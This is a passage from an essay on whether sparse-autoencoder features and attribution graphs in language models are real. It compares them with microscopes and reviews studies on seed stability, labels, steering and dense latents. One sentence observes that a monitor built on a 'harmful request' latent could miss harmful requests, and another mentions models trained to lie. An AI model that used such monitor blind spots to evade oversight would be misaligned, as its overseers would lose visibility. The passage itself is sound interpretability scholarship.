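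Bueno's conditions for an instrument-extended view are stricter about heat maps, because they require what the viewer sees to vary with the scene. The test with random weights comes close to checking this, and guided backpropagation fails it because its map barely changed when the network changed completely. With integrated gradients, the result depends partly on how the scores are displayed. Someone who sees only the size of each score still sees a bird when much of the network is random, but someone who sees positive and negative scores in different colours can notice that the scores have been scrambled. The person who sees the colours therefore has a better claim to be observing something about the network.

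For Shapere, the calculation of a gradient could count as part of the receptor, since it uses the network's own weights and researchers understand every step. An attribution graph is harder to classify because researchers compute its scores inside a substitute for the network. They seem to be in the same position as naval engineers who tow a scale model through a tank, observe its wake and infer what the ship's will be like. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025), which announced the release of the software, says the graphs "(partially) reveal" the steps a model took, but the word "reveal" fits the substitute's steps better than the original's.

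The astronomers who made the picture of M87 could test their programs on rings and discs they had drawn themselves. Ameisen and colleagues had no independent account of how Claude 3.5 Haiku works to compare their graphs with, so they had to change features inside the model and see what happened. This difference weakens the argument that the transcoder is part of the receptor, as Bouman said of the astronomers' programs.

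## Whether agreement between methods and successful intervention show that features are real

Ian Hacking trusted microscopes partly because different kinds of instruments agreed, and partly because microscopists could interfere with what they saw. Researchers can apply both tests to the features that sparse autoencoders find. They can check whether autoencoders trained separately have the same latents, and they can change a latent while a network is running and see how the network's output changes.

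### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder has two parts. The encoder turns a network's activations x into a much longer list of latent values f, and the decoder turns f back into an approximation of the activations, x̂:

f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

Here W_enc and W_dec are tables of weights, b_enc and b_dec are lists of constants, and σ is a function that sets most of the latents to zero. Training looks for the weights and constants that minimise

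‖x − x̂‖² + λS(f).

The first term is the squared error of the approximation. The second is the sparsity penalty, where S(f) grows with the activity of the latents and λ sets the penalty's weight. S(f) is often the sum of the latent values. A newer design called TopK keeps the k largest latents and sets the rest to zero, so it doesn't need the penalty.

Each latent has a decoder direction, the pattern it adds to x̂ when it is active. Suppose a layer has the activations (3, 4), and the autoencoder has three latents with the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). It can rebuild the activations exactly as 3 × (1, 0) + 4 × (0, 1), or as 5 × (0.6, 0.8). The latent values add up to 7 in the first case and 5 in the second, so the second has the smaller penalty.

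To steer a network, a researcher adds a multiple of a latent's decoder direction to the activations, then runs the later layers on the result. Adding two units of the third direction changes (3, 4) to (4.2, 5.6). To ablate the latent, she subtracts its whole contribution, which changes (3, 4) to (0, 0). She changes nothing else, so any difference in the output results from the edit.

### Autoencoders of different sizes

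Some researchers hoped that a large enough autoencoder would find the true list of a network's features. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, say that such a list would have to be unique, complete and atomic (its members can't be divided further). They compared eight autoencoders for GPT-2 Small, with 768 to 98,304 latents, and two for the larger Gemma 2 2B.

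The first method was to insert latents from a larger autoencoder into a smaller one. If the smaller one's approximation improves, the latent adds information it lacked. If the approximation gets worse, the smaller one already had that information and now counts it twice. The outcome depended mostly on cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles. In GPT-2, latents usually helped if their similarity to every latent in the smaller autoencoder was below 0.7. An autoencoder with 1,536 latents had 657 below this threshold when compared with one half its size. One of the 657 responded to the phrase "make sure". The smaller autoencoder's error was 0.48 higher than the larger one's when this latent was inactive and 0.77 higher when it was active.

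A realist can easily accept this, since a weak lens also misses things. The second result is harder for a realist to explain. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes. A small autoencoder might have six latents, one for each colour and each shape. A large one can have nine, one for each combination, so it needs only one active latent for a blue square instead of two. The sparsity penalty favours this for the same reason that it favoured (0.6, 0.8) above.

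Leask and colleagues looked for such combinations by training a second autoencoder on the decoder directions of the first. It broke a latent for Albert Einstein into parts that they labelled science, famous people, space, German, electricity and words starting with a capital E. Given only the descriptions of a latent's parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right latent from five options 73 per cent of the time. But the parts leave out a good deal, since the second autoencoder accounted for only 55 per cent of the variance in the directions.

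A stronger microscope shows smaller parts of what a weaker one showed. A larger autoencoder sometimes does this too, but it can also combine things that a smaller one kept separate. Finding a latent for Einstein therefore doesn't show that the network represents Einstein as a single unit, since the latent may exist only because the autoencoder was large enough to include it.

### Autoencoders with different random seeds

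In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two autoencoders of the same size, with 32,768 latents each, on the same part of Pythia 160M, a small language model. The autoencoders received the same text in the same order and differed only in the seed, which sets their initial random weights.

Latents have no fixed order, so Paulo and Belrose paired them across autoencoders with an algorithm that maximises average similarity. They did this once for the encoder weights and once for the decoder weights, and counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner both times with a similarity of at least 0.7. Only 42 per cent were shared. For autoencoders trained on Llama 3 8B, with about 131,000 latents each, the figure was 30 per cent. Even with nine autoencoders trained from different seeds, about 35 per cent of one autoencoder's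 latents appeared in none of the other eight. Some of these were easy to interpret, including one for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases.

Agreement was lower among larger autoencoders and rose with longer training. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an autoencoder gives a useful way of dividing up activations, not a list of the features the model "truly" uses.

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2 and found more agreement. On average, a latent reappeared in about 75 per cent of the other runs. About 52 per cent of latents were stable, reappearing in at least 95 per cent of runs, and about 10 per cent were unstable, reappearing in at most 5 per cent. The two studies aren't directly comparable, because Gerasimov and colleagues matched latents by decoder directions alone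 and used a different model and smaller autoencoders.

Chance can't explain the matches. In GPT-2's 768 dimensions, two random directions typically have an absolute cosine similarity of about 0.04, far below 0.7. Removing stable latents also harmed the network's predictions much more than removing unstable ones, even though the researchers removed four unstable latents for every stable one because unstable latents are active less often. Automatic descriptions of unstable latents mentioned fragments of words more than three times as often as descriptions of stable ones.

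The unstable latents weren't pure noise either. Their directions differed from run to run but lay in much the same region of activation space. For these latents, the evidence supports the reality of the shared region better than that of any one set of directions within it.

Agreement between runs also depends on the design of the autoencoder. Gerasimov and colleagues report these figures for three designs with similar numbers of active latents:

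| Design | Variance explained (%) | Stable latents (%) | Unstable latents (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparsity penalty on the sum | 83.3 | 81.0 | 0.3 |
| JumpReLU (a learned threshold for each latent) | 88.4 | 62.0 | 3.4 |
| TopK | 89.2 | 52.2 | 9.8 |

The design that gives the most consistent results reconstructs the activations least accurately. Researchers therefore shouldn't choose a design for its consistency alone, since a method can be consistent without being accurate, like a bathroom scale that always shows 70 kilograms.

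### What the autoencoders have in common

Skaer's two microscopes used different physics, whereas two autoencoders with different seeds are more like two microscopes of the same model from the same factory. Their agreement rules out errors from the random starting weights, but not errors from the text, the sparsity penalty or the assumption that features are directions whose contributions add up. In both seed studies, the autoencoders received the same data in the same order.

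The assumption about directions may be wrong in some cases. Leask and colleagues cite work suggesting that GPT-2 arranges the days of the week in a circle. An autoencoder can describe a circle only with several straight directions. If many autoencoders used the same directions, their agreement would show that autoencoders divide the circle in the same way, but not that the network divides it that way.

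The text can also produce latents that look meaningful. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained autoencoders on Pythia models and on copies of those models with random weights. A language model wrote a description of each latent, and the researchers scored the description by how well it predicted where the latent would be active. For the largest model tested (6.9 billion parameters), the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. When the researchers replaced each token's embedding with fresh random noise, the scores were close to chance.

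In random networks, latents tended to respond to one or a few particular tokens. In trained networks, they responded to a wider range of tokens in later layers, as one would expect if the network were combining information. Heap and colleagues' result means that a good description is poor evidence that training produced what it describes, but given this difference, they don't claim that autoencoders find nothing in trained networks.

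Agreement between seeds is better evidence. When Gerasimov and colleagues repeated their experiment on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable latents fell sharply, although the latents could still have high description scores. The autoencoders for the random model used the same text, sparsity rule and assumption about directions as the originals, so those things can't produce stable latents by themselves. But they could still determine the form in which something real appears, for instance by combining blue and square into one latent in every run.

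Labels are another source of shared error, because people and language models usually choose them from the texts that activate a latent most. Those texts show when the latent responds but not when it fails to. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, gave a language model up to 15 such texts for each latent, asked it to write ten similar ones, and measured how many of the new texts activated the latent. They used no labels, so a badly worded label couldn't affect the result.

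Of 1,347 latents with high interpretability scores, 82 responded to at most half of the new texts, and 23 to at most a fifth. Human judges rated 79 per cent of the texts that had failed to activate a latent as indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83 per cent for real examples. Most of the latents passed, but Tian and colleagues had already excluded almost four-fifths of their sample, mainly because those latents were rarely active or didn't respond to shortened versions of their own examples. Latents in larger autoencoders were less reliable on average. Someone who monitors a "harmful request" latent could miss harmful requests even if everything that activates it is harmful.

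### Latents that go along with a behaviour without driving it

Researchers often choose latents by how closely their activity correlates with some behaviour, then use them to change that behaviour. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) shows why this can fail. Suppose two activations are always equal and the network's output depends only on the second. The first predicts the output perfectly, but changing it has no effect on the output, and running the network on ordinary text wouldn't reveal this.

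Their example from a real model is the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak", for which Gemma 2 9B gives "Turkish" a probability of 0.349. A statistical method had selected 39 latents as relevant to the task and ranked them. Removing the top-ranked latent barely changed the probability. Removing the 23rd-ranked latent raised it to 0.403, though that edit was only a quarter as large, so on this prompt the latent had been making "Turkish" less likely.

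Guo and colleagues picked this example after seeing their overall results, so it doesn't show how often such things happen. Across four models, each with an autoencoder, predictions from the network's gradients got the direction of the change right for 91 to 97 per cent of the removals that had any effect. Predictions from a linear probe got it right for 17 to 35 per cent. The probe read only the last token and often predicted no change, which counted as wrong, so its low score doesn't mean that it usually predicted the wrong direction. The gradient predictions worked well for small edits but failed for most latents when the researchers steered at five times a latent's highest observed activation.

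None of this shows that the top-ranked latent corresponds to nothing, just as a microscopist who pushes a needle against a cell and sees no change hasn't shown that there is no cell. The latent may track something that the network represents but doesn't use here.

A label is more seriously wrong if the latent responds to something else. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, tested latents that were much more active on written-out reasoning than on ordinary web text. They took the top 100 latents from each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset. Then they inserted a few of the words that activated a latent most strongly into ordinary text. Between 45 and 90 per cent of the supposed reasoning latents became more active.

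This range includes weak effects. In the 14 main combinations, between 23 and 66 of the 100 latents showed a large effect. For 248 of the latents that the words did not affect, a language model wrote two kinds of text: some without reasoning, meant to activate the latent, and some that paraphrased reasoning, meant to leave it inactive. These texts worked well enough that none of the 248 met the researchers' criteria for a genuine reasoning feature. Many of the latents responded to phrases such as "Let's break down" or "We are given".

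These criteria are strict. A network could have a reasoning feature that sometimes misfires, just as a person can mistake a stranger for a friend, and a determined search will often find such mistakes. But if a word such as "wait" regularly activates a latent in text that contains no reasoning, the simpler explanation is that the latent responds to the word.

The sparsity penalty helps explain the pattern. The word "wait" looks much the same each time, while the reasoning around it can take many forms. Suppose the word contributes a strength of 1 in one direction, and the rest of the reasoning contributes 0.1 in each of 100 other directions, so that both have the same sum of squares. If the penalty is 0.4 times the sum of the latent values, the best value for each latent is 0.2 below the strength it is reconstructing, or zero if that would be negative. The latent for the word keeps a value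 of 0.8 and all the others fall to zero. Every autoencoder with this penalty would tend to drop the same directions, so comparing autoencoders trained from different seeds wouldn't reveal that the rest of the reasoning was missing.

Ma and colleagues acknowledge that reasoning might be spread across many latents. They also steered one model with its top three candidate latents and gave it mathematics and science questions. Accuracy fell in five of the six comparisons and stayed the same in the other, with the largest drop from 37.9 to 13.6 per cent. The steering clearly affected the model, but the lower accuracy isn't good evidence that the latents stood for reasoning, because damage unrelated to reasoning could also lower it.

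### Interventions that worked

Some latents are active on more than a tenth of all tokens, even though the method is designed to keep latents mostly inactive. Many researchers suspected that these "dense" latents were artifacts of training. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) tested this by deleting the directions of the dense latents from Gemma 2 2B's activations and training a new autoencoder on what was left. If training produced dense latents regardless of the data, they should have reappeared, but almost none did. When the researchers instead deleted the directions of an equal number of ordinary latents, dense latents still appeared.

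This is similar to how a microscopist would test suspicious dots, by washing something out of the specimen and checking whether the dots disappear. The test shows that the dense latents depend on something in the activations. To find out what the network does with it, Sun and colleagues removed a pair of dense latents whose activity closely followed the model's uncertainty about the next word, and the uncertainty changed. The effect was much smaller when they froze the step that rescales the activations, which suggests that the model uses the direction this pair represents to adjust its confidence through that step.

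In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) predicted the effects of their interventions before making them. They calculated from the weights alone which output tokens each latent should make more likely, and picked latents whose top tokens formed a coherent group, such as "freezer", "refrigeration" and "ice". They then removed each one on a prompt where it was active, and compared the effect with that of removing a latent of matched size whose top tokens formed no such group. The chosen latent had the larger effect on the predicted token's score in 88 to 100 per cent of pairs, depending on the layer and model. The median change was between 0.8 and 7.1 for the chosen latents and at most 0.13 for the others. If the other scores stay the same, a change of 0.8 alters a token's odds by a factor of about 2.2.

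The weights and the effects of removal are different kinds of evidence, so their agreement is more convincing than agreement between seeds. But the agreement is partly built in, because a direction that lines up with the output weights for "ice" will raise the score of "ice" unless later layers interfere, even if the network never uses that direction to represent cold things. The result also applies only to latents with a coherent group of tokens, about a quarter of those in the Gemma models.

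Steering can be quite precise. In *Superposition Without Interference?*, Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026) asked a version of Gemma 2 2B how many pages Mike writes in a year if he writes a three-page letter to two friends twice a week. Whenever the latent for "Mike" became active, they swapped it for one associated with the prefix "aqua". The model's solution named Aquaman as the letter writer but still correctly calculated 3 × 2 × 2 × 52 = 624.

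An edit that replaces the name and leaves the arithmetic unchanged is much more informative than one that only lowers a score. The model wrote "Aquaman" rather than "aquarium", which suggests that other latents carried the information that the sentence needed a person. But Miller and colleagues had first trained the autoencoder with an extra penalty that pushed its directions towards right angles, inserted it halfway through the model so that all information had to pass through it, and then adjusted the model to work with it. Their result shows that people can build a network in which such edits work cleanly, but not that an ordinary network already has this structure.

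### Models with a known structure

Hacking could trust what he saw of the shrunken grid because people had made it. Gerasimov and colleagues similarly made artificial activations from directions they had chosen themselves. They chose 100 directions in a 32-dimensional space, 80 general ones and 20 lying in a single plane. They added up eight of these directions to make each set of activations, then trained TopK autoencoders with different seeds on the result.

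The autoencoders recovered the first 80 directions almost perfectly. The other 20 reappeared in only about a quarter of comparisons and matched the originals poorly, although the autoencoders partly recovered the plane they lay in. This makes sense because many different combinations of directions in a plane add up to the same point, so the point alone doesn't show which directions were combined. The researchers later recovered some of the 20 by grouping examples in which only one unstable latent was active.

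This is a useful test because it includes a case that the method gets wrong, like the disc the astronomers used to check their picture of M87. It also reproduces the pattern in GPT-2, where some latents are stable and others change within a shared region. But Gerasimov and colleagues caution that this doesn't prove every unstable latent in a real model arises the same way. Their artificial data also consist of a few directions added together, which is what an autoencoder assumes. Recovering the 80 directions shows that the method works when this assumption holds, but not whether it holds for GPT-2.

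A closer counterpart to the grid is a working network whose designers chose its internal steps. David Lindner and colleagues built Tracr, a tool that makes such networks by translating a short human-written program into the weights of a transformer, the type of network used for language models. Researchers can then check an interpretation of the network against the program. But these networks are an easier test of a method than trained ones, because Tracr gives each variable its own place, whereas trained networks seem to pack many features into overlapping directions.

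A metal grid is sharper than a cell, so the shrunken grid has the same weakness to a lesser degree. Microscopists could reduce it by putting the grid and the cell on the same slide and viewing them together. The nearest equivalent would be to plant a known feature in an ordinary trained network, as researchers planted beliefs in the models they trained to lie, but the same doubt about planted and learned states would apply.

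### What a successful edit leaves open

A follower of van Fraassen can treat steering the same way she treats microinjection. She can believe that a certain change to the numbers will make "Aquaman" appear on the screen instead of "Mike", without believing that the network contained a feature for Mike.

Another doubt, unrelated to van Fraassen, is that steering may put a network into a state that no text would produce. In the example of the two equal activations, changing only the second alters the output, but it also makes the two unequal, which never happens in ordinary use. The effect then shows how the network responds to an artificial state. Similarly, aspirin relieves headaches, but a lack of aspirin doesn't cause them. Removing an active latent is usually a milder change than adding a large amount of one, though it can also produce an artificial state.

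Researchers can reduce this second doubt by experiment. If "Mike" is the right label for a latent, swapping the latent should affect sentences about Mike but not sentences about Peter. If the latent stands for any male first name, or for whoever the story is about, the results will differ. Ma and colleagues ran this kind of test on reasoning latents, and the labels failed. A label that passed many such tests would deserve more confidence, though a committed agnostic could still decline to believe it.

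An edit can work even when no fixed label would be right. Sun and colleagues studied a pair of dense latents that seemed to distinguish facts about casinos from a search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare from a press conference in another. Steering towards either latent shifted the model's writing towards the matching topic. When a language model compared the new writing with examples from the same text, it rated only about 4 per cent of cases unclear, compared with 71 per cent when the examples came from other texts. Sun and colleagues suggest that the direction might track whichever topic is current, like a bookmark. If so, a researcher who had seen only the first text could have labelled one of the latents "casinos" and steered with it successfully, but still been wrong about what it was.
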